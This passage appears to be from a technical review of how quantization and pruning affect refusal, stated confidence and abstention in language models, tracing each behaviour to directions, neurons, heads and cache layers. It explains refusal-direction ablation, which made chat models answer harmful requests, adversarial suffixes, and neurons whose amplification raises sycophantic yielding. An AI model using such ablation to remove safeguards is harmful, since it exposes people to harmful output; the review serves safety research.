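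### How to compute a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. A direction is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream. An activation's projection is its dot product with that vector after the vector is scaled to length 1, and it measures how far the activation points in that direction.

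To compute the direction, one runs the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

r = mean(x on harmful instructions) − mean(x on harmless instructions)

If the averages were (3, 5) and (1, 5), r would be (2, 0). The second number is large, but it is the same in both sets, so subtraction cancels it.

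Each layer and token position gives a different candidate. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 160 instructions of each kind, 128 to compute the candidates and 32 to choose among them. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a quick way to choose. The method removes each candidate from the residual stream in turn and selects the one whose removal most reduces the probability that the reply's first token is a typical refusal opening such as "Sorry", relative to all other tokens.

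Two interventions then test whether the direction is responsible for refusal. Ablation removes it from every activation, at all layers and positions:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Addition puts r into the activations of a harmless prompt at one layer. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation made chat models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and that addition made them refuse harmless ones. Both tests change activations, so they show that refusal depends on the direction without showing which weights put it there.

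*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports more than one refusal direction. It computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of unclear instructions. The directions differed, though those for safety and content policy resembled each other more than the rest. Yet steering the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation left other refusal components in place. A single direction can therefore control refusal well without being the only place where a model represents it, so a check that tracks one direction could miss damage to another.

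Abstention, where a model says "I don't know", may need a separate direction from safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In every layer, the activations for the two kinds were less alike than those for the control prompts. The two might still share part of a direction, but a direction computed from harmful requests may not also control abstention.

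### The direction in compressed models

Chhabra and Khalili recomputed the direction in compressed copies of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compressed the models with LLM.int8(), AWQ, magnitude pruning (which removes the smallest weights) and Wanda pruning. They ran Wanda once with refusals as its sample text and once with ordinary instructions. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and recomputed directions. It also gives the percentage of harmful requests answered before and after compression, for plain requests and for requests with an adversarial suffix (a string of text designed to break refusal).

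| Model and method | Cosine similarity | Plain requests | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LLM.int8() | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B, AWQ | 0.996 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda with refusals | 0.351 | 16 → 17 | 9 → 13 |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda with ordinary text | 0.539 | 16 → 17 | 9 → 24 |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 16 → 60 | 9 → 35 |
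| Llama-3-8B, LLM.int8() | 0.990 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B, AWQ | 0.994 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda with refusals | 0.732 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda with ordinary text | 0.902 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 13 |

Quantization turned the refusal direction by five to eight degrees, while pruning turned it by up to 70. Ablating or adding the direction still worked in the compressed models. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original direction.

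The harmful-answer rates don't fit this explanation well. Two pruned copies of Llama-2-7B have almost the same similarity, 0.351 and 0.337, but one answered 17% of plain harmful requests and the other 60%. In Llama-3-8B, the copy whose direction changed less lost more refusals. These rates come from keyword matching on 100 prompts, so the smaller differences mean little, but the gap between 17% and 60% is too large to be noise.

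Some of the low similarities may also come from how the direction was chosen. In all three pruned copies of Llama-2-7B, the procedure picked a vector four tokens earlier in the prompt than in the original model, and vectors from two positions can differ even in an unchanged model. The similarity was 0.902 in the one pruned copy that kept the original layer and position, Llama-3-8B with ordinary text.

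Chhabra and Khalili state a compression rate of 50% for every method, which for quantization would mean about 8 bits per weight. If that applies to their AWQ models, they did not test the refusal direction at 4 bits, where most of the refusal losses in other studies occur.

The model can lose refusals even if the direction is perfectly preserved, because the subtraction cancels any error that affects both sets of prompts equally. Suppose the model in the small example refuses whenever the projection is above 2, and a jailbreak prompt has a projection of 2.2. If rounding lowers every projection by 0.5, the averages fall from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5. Their difference is still 2 and the cosine similarity is exactly 1, but the jailbreak prompt's projection falls to 1.7, so the model answers it.

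Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the gap between harmful and harmless prompts could halve without changing it. Errors in the later layers, which turn the signal into a refusal, can also prevent the refusal while leaving the signal intact. An evaluator would learn more by comparing each prompt's projection onto the original model's direction before and after compression, paying most attention to the prompts near the boundary.

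### Recognising danger at three precisions

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tried to measure recognition of danger separately from refusal. They read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They then apply the Jacobian lens, a matrix that estimates how a small change in one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. Applying the lens to an activation gives a ranking of tokens that the model tends to produce somewhere in the text that follows, rather than a prediction of the next token.

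Prosvirnin and colleagues use 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. For each request, they count how many of the top 100 tokens in each layer belong to a fixed list of 170 safety words about refusal, risk and illegality. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is an AUROC that measures how well this count separates the two groups.

The 4-bit values below are calculated from the changes the paper reports. An answer counts as harmful if a separate grading model scored it at 0.5 or more.

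| Model | SafetyAUC, 16 → 4 bits | Harmful answers (%), 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 6.7 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 34.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 90.4 → 87.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 20.4 → 18.8 |

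At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, the smallest ordinary model lost some recognition but gave slightly fewer harmful answers. The copy without its refusal direction regained some recognition, perhaps because rounding partly undid the edit.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also count words that suggest willingness to comply. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits, these words became more common on forbidden requests relative to harmless requests, which the researchers call the main vulnerability of quantized models. Their own behavioural test doesn't support this, since harmful answers did not increase in any of the six models. The increase in these words may be an early sign of a weakness that stronger attacks would expose. It may also reflect a change in phrasing, because polite refusals contain many of the same words.

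Recognition and behaviour also don't always match at full precision. The copy with extra safety training separates the two sets of prompts as well as Qwen3-4B does, but the grader marked over a third of its replies harmful. Many of those marks are probably errors, since the replies describe the request as illegal and then offer a long, safer alternative.

The protocol also scores each layer, and in four of the six models the layers that best separated the two sets of prompts were nearly the same at 4 bits as at 16. Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that these scores are correlational. A layer in which danger is easy to read may only carry a signal that an earlier layer computed. The researchers mention that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour, but they had picked those layers using the refusal direction, not these scores.

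### From a direction back to neurons, heads and weights

The residual stream is a sum, so its projection onto the refusal direction is also a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each attention and MLP block before the layer where the projection is measured. In each layer, only two matrices add to the stream directly, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP. Chhabra and Khalili's directions come from layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, so the weights that create them are in the first half of the network, and the later layers use them.

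The same calculation works for a single neuron. A neuron with activation a and outgoing weights w adds a(r̂·w) to the projection. If its activation averages 6 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, and r̂·w is 0.1, the neuron adds 0.5 to the gap between them. The calculation also works for attention heads, which run side by side within an attention layer, each with its own share of the four attention matrices. To test whether a neuron or head is responsible for refusal, one replaces its output with its average over many prompts and counts the refusals again.

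These parts differ enormously in size, as the figures for Llama-2-7B show.

| Part | Number in the model | Weights in each | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 352,256 | 12,288 | 0.0002% |
| Head | 1,024 | 2.1 million | 0.03% |
| Layer | 32 | 202 million | 3% |

The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated in Llama-2-chat by scoring would therefore fill about one layer, though they are scattered across the network. The number of "safety neurons" reported for a model depends on what counts as a neuron (Wei and colleagues use the word for single weights) and on where the researcher sets the cutoff. Sparse autoencoders let researchers study patterns of activation instead of neurons. These small auxiliary networks express an activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*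 used them and found a core of patterns common to all 11 categories of refusal, plus others that shape how each kind of refusal sounds.

To get from a direction to individual weights, take a matrix W that writes to the stream and has inputs a. Its contribution to the projection is

r̂ᵀWa = Σᵢⱼ r̂ᵢWᵢⱼaⱼ

A rounding error eᵢⱼ in one weight changes this by r̂ᵢeᵢⱼaⱼ. The absolute value of that change is the rounding-aware score with r̂ᵢaⱼ in place of the gradient. This version takes less compute, but it measures only the error's direct effect on the matrix's output and leaves out any effect through later layers.

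This formula also shows why a simple mechanism doesn't always give a small mask. If the refusal direction had equal entries in all 4,096 positions of the stream, each entry would be 1/64 in size, and all the weights a neuron uses to write to the stream would be equally important. Real directions are less even, but refusal can depend on one direction and still involve a very large number of weights. Wei and colleagues found that a few ranks of each matrix account for refusal, which fits this picture better than a handful of special weights would.

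### Rounding one layer of the cache at a time

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, looked for the layers responsible by rounding the key-value (KV) cache one layer at a time. While a model writes, this cache stores each layer's key and value vectors for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. In long conversations the cache can take up more memory than anything else, so developers often quantize it. The study rounded these stored activations and left all the weights at 16 bits, so its results apply only indirectly to weight quantization.

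They measured the flip rate, the share of the original model's refusals that become answers. Unlike the shift, it ignores answers that become refusals, so a refusal that was nearly a tie counts as damage if it flips. For each model, they rounded the keys and values of one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single scale for the whole layer. They ran this scan on 63 prompts of their own and, for five models, again on the 520 requests in AdvBench. Layer numbers start at 0.

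| Model | Most sensitive layer on the 63 prompts | Flip rate (%) | Same layer on AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 28 | 68.8 | 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 32 | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 of 30 | 33.3 | 17.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 of 48 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 32 | 19.6 | 3.1 |

The location clearly differs between models, but only Qwen2.5-7B has one layer that matters far more than almost all the others on both sets. Yi-1.5-9B's 23.5% is eight refusals out of 34. On AdvBench, its layer 12 came first with 5.9%, and layer 31 did not stand out. Layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B led on both sets, but on AdvBench it flipped 15 refusals and layer 10 flipped 12. Xu and colleagues take the lack of a peak in Yi-1.5-9B as a sign that refusal is spread over many layers. That may be right, though a scan with 34 refusals could also easily produce a false peak.

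Restoring precision in selected layers confirms the result for Qwen2.5-7B. With the whole cache at 4 bits and finer scales, the model answered 90.3% of the AdvBench requests that it had refused. This fell to 1.9% when Xu and colleagues kept layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits, but only to 88.9% when they instead kept two layers chosen by attention patterns at 16 bits.

The evidence that layer 0 matters for refusal in particular is weaker. With the whole cache at 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose 1,803-fold and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. The scan would look the same if the entire model relied on layer 0's keys. Mistral-7B is better evidence of damage to refusal itself, since it lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

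A layer's sensitivity also depends on the quantizer. On AdvBench, rounding the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B with one scale for the whole layer flipped 56.3% of refusals. With a separate scale and offset for each token, rounding it flipped none, while the result for layer 0 became slightly worse. A scan with the coarser quantizer would therefore have identified the last layer as a safety layer, but protecting it would have been unnecessary with the finer one.

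The effects of rounding individual layers are also not additive. In Mistral-7B, rounding the first four layers flipped 81.6% of refusals, but rounding all 32 flipped 60.5%. Worse damage can look like recovery when a judge misclassifies broken text as a refusal. Xu and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, where rounding the keys alone flipped 18 refusals and rounding both keys and values flipped eight. For 16 requests that the model answered only when the keys alone were rounded, the answers averaged 1,137 characters. With both rounded, the replies to those requests were garbled fragments averaging 76 characters.

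### Why the keys cause most of the damage

Xu and colleagues report that at 4 bits, the keys alone account for 76–102% of the damage in eight of nine models. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the keys flipped 92.2% of refusals, compared with 0.6% for rounding only the values.

The counts don't fully support the summary. Llama-3.1-8B lost only four refusals in total and Gemma-2-9B lost one. Mistral-Small-24B lost none when both keys and values were rounded, so it has no damage to attribute to either. The shares also overlap. In Mistral-7B, rounding the keys alone flipped 38 refusals, the values alone 29, and both together 50, which would attribute 76% of the damage to the keys and 58% to the values.

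The keys' mean squared rounding errors were also 4 to 87 times those of the values. So the result may reflect which vectors round badly more than where a model represents refusal. A large e in Δb ≈ Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ can explain the result without an unusually large g.

The large errors come partly from outlier channels, which are single positions in the key or value vector with a far wider range than the rest. In layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the 5% of channels with the largest activations flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none. Rounding the half with the smallest activations also flipped none, while rounding a random half flipped 49.3%. Each comparison rounds the same number of channels, so the results show that some channels matter more than others.

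Xu and colleagues connect this to the refusal direction by measuring how much of the rounding error points along it. The error along that direction was 7.50 for layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 for layer 3 of Mistral-7B, about eight times less. Most of that gap comes from the overall size of the error, which was 131.7 for Qwen and 29.2 for Mistral. The share along the direction was 5.7% for Qwen and 3.1% for Mistral. Two models are too few to show that this share predicts lost refusals.

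For weight quantization, the study gives a reason to examine the key matrices but not enough evidence to mark them for protection. Rounding a key matrix puts errors into the keys, but the size of those errors depends on the range of the weights. Errors from rounding the cache depend on the range of the keys, which can be extreme even when the weights are unremarkable. Qi and colleagues' weight scores pointed instead to the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. Someone with a damaged 4-bit build could repeat the scan on its weights, restoring one layer at a time and running paired tests on several hundred prompts.

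### Looking for the source of stereotypes

The methods for refusal don't carry over directly to social bias, which has no natural contrast like the one between harmful and harmless instructions. Subtracting the average activation for texts about men from the average for texts about women gives a direction for gender, which a model needs to use pronouns correctly. Compression could preserve that direction perfectly while making the model more biased, and removing it would harm the model's grammar as well as reduce stereotyping.

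Swapping activations between two runs comes closer. Suppose a model makes "she" four times as likely as "he" after "The nurse said that", and "he" four times as likely as "she" after "The man said that". One can rerun the nurse sentence with a single attention head's output replaced by its output from the man sentence. If "she" is now only twice as likely as "he", the head accounts for ln 2 / ln 16, or a quarter, of the log-odds gap between the sentences. Repeating this for every head and neuron gives a ranking. The shares need not sum to one, for the same reason that the keys' and values' shares did not. A high-ranking head may also only pass on the word "man", so the test needs control sentences in which gender does determine the pronoun.

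Such a search would find the parts behind a preference for stereotyped wording, but 4-bit rounding hardly changed that preference in Marcuzzi and colleagues' tests. To trace the shift on BBQ's ambiguous questions, one would pair each question with a version in which the text gives the answer, swap activations between the two, and measure the probability of the answer "there is no way to tell".

None of the compression studies described here has done either kind of search. Al Hakim and colleagues scored weights on stereotyped sentences without checking which heads or neurons those weights belong to, and Marcuzzi and colleagues measured only outputs. So far, then, the case for protecting particular parts of a network to prevent a rise in bias rests only on scores, without a mechanism to explain them.

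## Tracing confidence to parts of the network

Researchers understand how a model regulates its confidence much better than how it produces stereotypes. They have found neurons that control how spread out the token probabilities are, and other parts that determine the confidence a model states in words. This work all used uncompressed models, so its relevance to quantization is inferred.

### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

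A normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its length just before the output matrix computes the logits, so a neuron can shrink every logit at once by making the stream longer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that entropy neurons in the last MLP work this way.

The output matrix maps a few directions in the residual stream to nearly zero, and these directions form its effective null space. An entropy neuron adds its output along them, so it has almost no direct effect on the logits. But this output increases the stream's norm, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks the part of the stream that determines the logits.

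Suppose this part has length 4 and gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. An entropy neuron adds 3 units at right angles to it, which makes the total length √(4² + 3²) = 5. The normalisation now divides by 5 instead of 4, which multiplies every logit by 0.8.

| | Logits | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5, 24.5, 9.0 |
| Neuron active | 1.6, 0.8, 0 | 60.6, 27.2, 12.2 |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the top token's probability falls by about six percentage points. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are, and it rises from 0.83 to 0.91. A temperature of 1.25 would have the same effect here, but it would apply in every context, not only in those that activate the neuron.

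### Finding entropy neurons and switching them off

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each last-layer neuron's outgoing weights by the output matrix, which approximates the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. They looked for neurons with large weights whose effect was nearly the same for every token, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They selected six in GPT-2 Small, an early model with 768 positions in its stream. When the output matrix's directions are ordered from strongest to weakest response, the response drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, and the six neurons write almost entirely to the dozen or so directions that remain.

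They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, both with and without holding the normalisation's divisor fixed, and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For entropy neurons, the divisor accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma-2B. In LLaMA-2-7B, replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages changed the entropy but seldom changed the most likely token.

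A single neuron can strongly affect a model's confidence in some contexts. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small predicts the rest of it very confidently, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active. Holding that neuron at its level before the repetition cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70% on artificially repeated text and up to 20% on natural repetitions. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA-2-7B shows the same pattern.

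*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the proposed mechanism. Removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In copies of the model retrained to run without LayerNorm, removing these neurons had almost no effect on the loss.

It is less clear how much these neurons matter for a modern chat model. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction in running text, not answers to questions. They also found that a Pythia model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, had a more pronounced null space than one trained without it. Entropy neurons may therefore be weaker in models trained without dropout. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, which differ in confidence, and found largely the same entropy neurons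 in both. Something else must account for the difference in confidence, so protecting entropy neurons would not preserve it. The neurons may also regulate how readily a model copies from its prompt, a possibility that *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which change confidence by acting on the logits directly. When a model is very unsure, its best guess is close to the overall frequency of each token in the training text. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from those frequencies by adding to each logit an amount proportional to the token's log frequency, measured from the average.

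For example, suppose that three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have frequencies of 10%, 20% and 70%. Adding half the centred log-frequencies gives logits of 1.56, 0.91 and 0.53, and the top token's probability falls from 66.5% to 53.2%. Unlike an entropy neuron, a neuron of this kind can change how the tokens rank. An adjustment slightly more than twice as large would put the most common token first.

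The researchers found these neurons in Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, by ablating each neuron while keeping the logits fixed along the frequency direction. One of the neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens. This brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies because the model tends to overpredict them.

### Where a model computes its stated confidence

When a model rates its confidence as "85", it could calculate that number only when asked, or draw it from a signal it has already stored. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, a Google chat model. They gave the model a trivia question with its own earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

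The confidence signal appears at the newline token straight after the answer. Adding a "high confidence" direction to the activations there raised the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. The same intervention had no effect at the token just after the newline. At the last token before the rating, it worked best in layers 30–35. Copying the newline's activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating.

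They also blocked attention between particular tokens in a short version of the prompt. Preventing the last token from attending to the newline changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking its attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to assess an answer as it finishes writing it and retrieve the result later. However, the rise from 10% to 21% is small enough that the signal may also take other routes. In a longer prompt, blocking the newline had no effect, perhaps because the signal also travelled through the tokens in between.

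Attention retrieves the stored signal through the newline's keys and values, so rounding the key-value cache could disturb the model's stated confidence even if all the weights stayed at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues tested only how rounding the cache affects refusal.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts that make stated confidence too high in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They needed a smooth measure of a number that the model has not yet written, so they used a difference between logits:

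mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Changes in this score correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. The researchers took questions that the model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, and kept the cases where confidence fell. They then ranked each connection between two parts of the network by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the slope of the score. Removing the 3,000 highest-ranked connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the score.

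A small share of the connections can still require a large mask. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, nine of Qwen2.5-3B's ten most important components are whole MLP blocks. These make up a quarter of the model's 36 MLP blocks, and most are in the later layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, one attention head in layer 14 has the largest individual effect.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that intervening on ten components can greatly reduce calibration error. They either replaced the components' activations with an average or steered them by subtracting a multiple of an "overconfidence" direction. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA.

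| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering at strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Replacing with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The two interventions with the lowest ECE have a worse Brier score than the milder one, so they may have removed useful differences in confidence between answers. A model that is right a fifth of the time and always reports 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16, close to the scores in the last two rows.

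The components do not seem to detect errors either. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered the confidence score by 8.5 on average, but substituting another plausible wrong answer lowered it by 7.7 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. The model appears to be confident in an answer because it gave that answer. Leaving these components unchanged in a compressed model would preserve that overconfidence.

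### Token probability and stated confidence

Stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens seem to depend mostly on different parts of the network. In Gemma-3-27B, several measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38%. Interventions at the token that produces the answer's first word did not change the later confidence rating. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their search with the answer's logit as the target, only three of the ten most important components were also in the top ten for stated confidence.

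Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that Qwen2.5-7B has an accurate internal estimate of its chance of answering correctly, which its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They trained one linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) to predict how often the model gets a question right and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but the cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 in every layer.

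Nearly perpendicular probes are weaker evidence of separation than they seem, because activations are highly correlated and two probes can draw on different ones yet give similar predictions. Miao and Ungar instead compared directions calculated from differences between averages. The similarity between these directions was +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem in the same reply. The relationship evidently depends on the prompt and the method.

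The steering results are more convincing evidence that a confidence direction affects what the model writes. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 48%, and steering lowered it to as little as 18% and raised it to as much as 88%.

Damage to entropy neurons could change the probability a model assigns to an answer without changing the number it writes after "Confidence:", so protecting one kind of confidence may not protect the other.

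### "I don't know" and unfamiliar subjects

A model's first token often determines whether it abstains. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) divides the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all other tokens, then compares the highest logit in each group. Each attention head and MLP block contributes separately to the difference between these two logits. The paper reports that a limited set of these components controls the preference for answering or abstaining.

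The leading account of how models handle unfamiliar subjects is that they decline by default. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, describes a circuit that makes the model decline unless features for a known person, place or thing suppress it. If a vaguely familiar name suppresses the circuit, the model may invent facts because it knows little about the subject. The review also describes work that found that a very small number of neurons carry signs that a question is ambiguous. Changing those neurons made a model ask for clarification instead of answering.

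If this account is right, rounding could reduce abstention either by weakening the default or by making the features for known subjects respond to unknown ones. These faults would be in different weights, so a drop in "I don't know" answers wouldn't by itself show which weights to protect.

### Neurons tied to false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts that an answer is false. They measured each neuron's share of its MLP's output during the answer and trained a classifier designed to use as few neurons as possible. In six models of 4 to 70 billion weights, it used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. It identified false answers to trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that do not exist, it was more accurate than the random-neuron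 classifiers in five models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B (43% against 51%).

Amplifying the chosen neurons generally made the models accept more false premises, give in to mistaken corrections more often and answer more harmful requests, though the increase was not steady in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. Damage to them could therefore affect both confidence and refusal.

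In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) replicated the detection in two models with four billion weights each, but found much smaller effects from changing the neurons. Setting nine of them to zero in Gemma-3-4B lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop wasn't specific to the chosen nine. Switching off neurons that cause false answers should also raise accuracy, not lower it. Accuracy may have fallen because the scoring counted explicit refusals as wrong.

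The classifier's choice of neurons was also fairly arbitrary. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons it chose in Gemma-3-4B correlated above 0.7 with a neuron it left out. A mask built from the chosen neurons would still let their near-duplicates be rounded. But if many neurons carry the same signal, their rounding errors may partly cancel, which would reduce the need to protect any of them.

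### What rounding could do to an entropy neuron

There appears to be no published test of how quantization affects entropy neurons, so we have to infer their likely weak points from the mechanism. An entropy neuron's direct effect on the logits is close to zero only because its outgoing weights point almost exactly into the null space. There is no reason to expect rounding errors to point the same way. In GPT-2 Small, the null space covers about 12 of 768 directions, so roughly 98% of a random error's squared length would fall outside it and affect the logits.

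In the earlier example, where the neuron's output had length 3, a 10% error would leak about 0.3 units into other directions. The total length of 5 would hardly change, so the shrinking would still work, but the leak would raise some logits and lower others. If it raised the second token's logit from 0.8 to 1.1, the top token's probability would fall from 60.6% to 55.3%, and no single temperature could restore all three probabilities. The effect would usually be smaller, because a random error would rarely line up so well with one token. Rounding the output matrix could cause a similar leak, because directions that previously had no effect on the logits could start to change them.

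However, large weights don't necessarily receive large errors. Quantizers usually group weights along a matrix's inputs, which in the last matrix of an MLP are the neurons. An entropy neuron's weights therefore share groups with its neighbours' weights, and will often be the largest or smallest in them. Round-to-nearest with an offset stores the largest and smallest weights in a group exactly, as it did with 0.45 in the first worked example, so the neighbours' weights would have the largest errors.

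Errors in earlier layers could also make the neuron less active. In the contexts where it normally acts, the top token's probability would rise from 60.6% towards 66.5%, while confidence elsewhere stayed the same. An answer that started at 60.6% could then end up with higher confidence than one at 63%. Refitting one temperature for the whole model would not restore the original order, so damage to entropy neurons could, in principle, be a reason to protect weights.

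A first check, requiring no prompts, could measure how much of each entropy neuron's outgoing weight vector lies in the null space before and after rounding. If the share hardly changes, there is little reason to store those weights at 16 bits, though one would still need to check the neuron's activity on real text.

### Building a sensitivity score for confidence

ECE is a poor choice of loss for a confidence score because it jumps when an answer moves between bins, which can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose the bins are ten points wide, and a model gives a wrong answer at 79% confidence and a right one at 81%. The answers fall into different bins, so ECE is (0.79 + 0.19)/2 = 0.49. If the wrong answer's confidence rises to 81%, both answers share a bin with 50% accuracy and ECE falls to 0.31, although the model has become more confident in a mistake. The Brier score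 correctly gets worse, rising from 0.330 to 0.346.

ECE has a slope between these jumps, but the slope is the same for every answer in a bin. If a bin is overconfident overall, raising the confidence of a right answer increases ECE as much as raising that of a wrong one, so a score built on this slope would not help identify which answers should get lower confidence.

Entropy is smooth and needs no answer key. Its slope with respect to each logit is

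∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the slopes are −0.28, +0.14 and +0.14, so raising the top logit lowers the entropy and raising either of the others increases it. Backpropagation carries these slopes through the normalisation to every weight. The rounding-aware score, averaged over doubtful questions, then becomes

Confidence score = mean |(∂H/∂w)·δ|

The calculation has to include the path through the normalisation, because a shortcut that multiplied a neuron's weights directly by the output matrix, like the direct calculation for the refusal direction, would give entropy neurons a score near zero. For multiple-choice questions, it would be better to calculate entropy over the answer letters alone, since entropy over the whole vocabulary also rises when the model is only unsure how to phrase its reply.

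Entropy does not depend on whether an answer is right, so this score finds the weights that control confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. That suits keeping a compressed model close to the original. The Brier score is better for protecting the match between confidence and accuracy, but computing it requires knowing the correct answers.

For abstention, the margin can replace H:

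M = highest abstaining logit − highest answering logit

The logarithm of a probability gives less weight to questions on which the model abstains firmly, but this margin does not, so the developer would have to select the close calls, where M is near zero and a rounding error is most likely to reverse the choice. The developer would also have to check that the model abstains on these questions because it is uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to two-option questions, then removed it from those on which models had chosen it. The models then answered about 66% of these correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A score built from such questions would partly identify weights that respond to the word "Unknown". Matched pairs of open and answered questions, as suggested for BBQ, would also help.

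Zhao and colleagues' logit difference could be used in the same way to find the weights behind stated confidence. The three scores would probably identify different weights, so a developer would first have to decide which kind of confidence the application uses. No published study appears to have kept the weights behind any of these kinds of confidence at higher precision.

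## Testing whether the marked weights carry the behaviour

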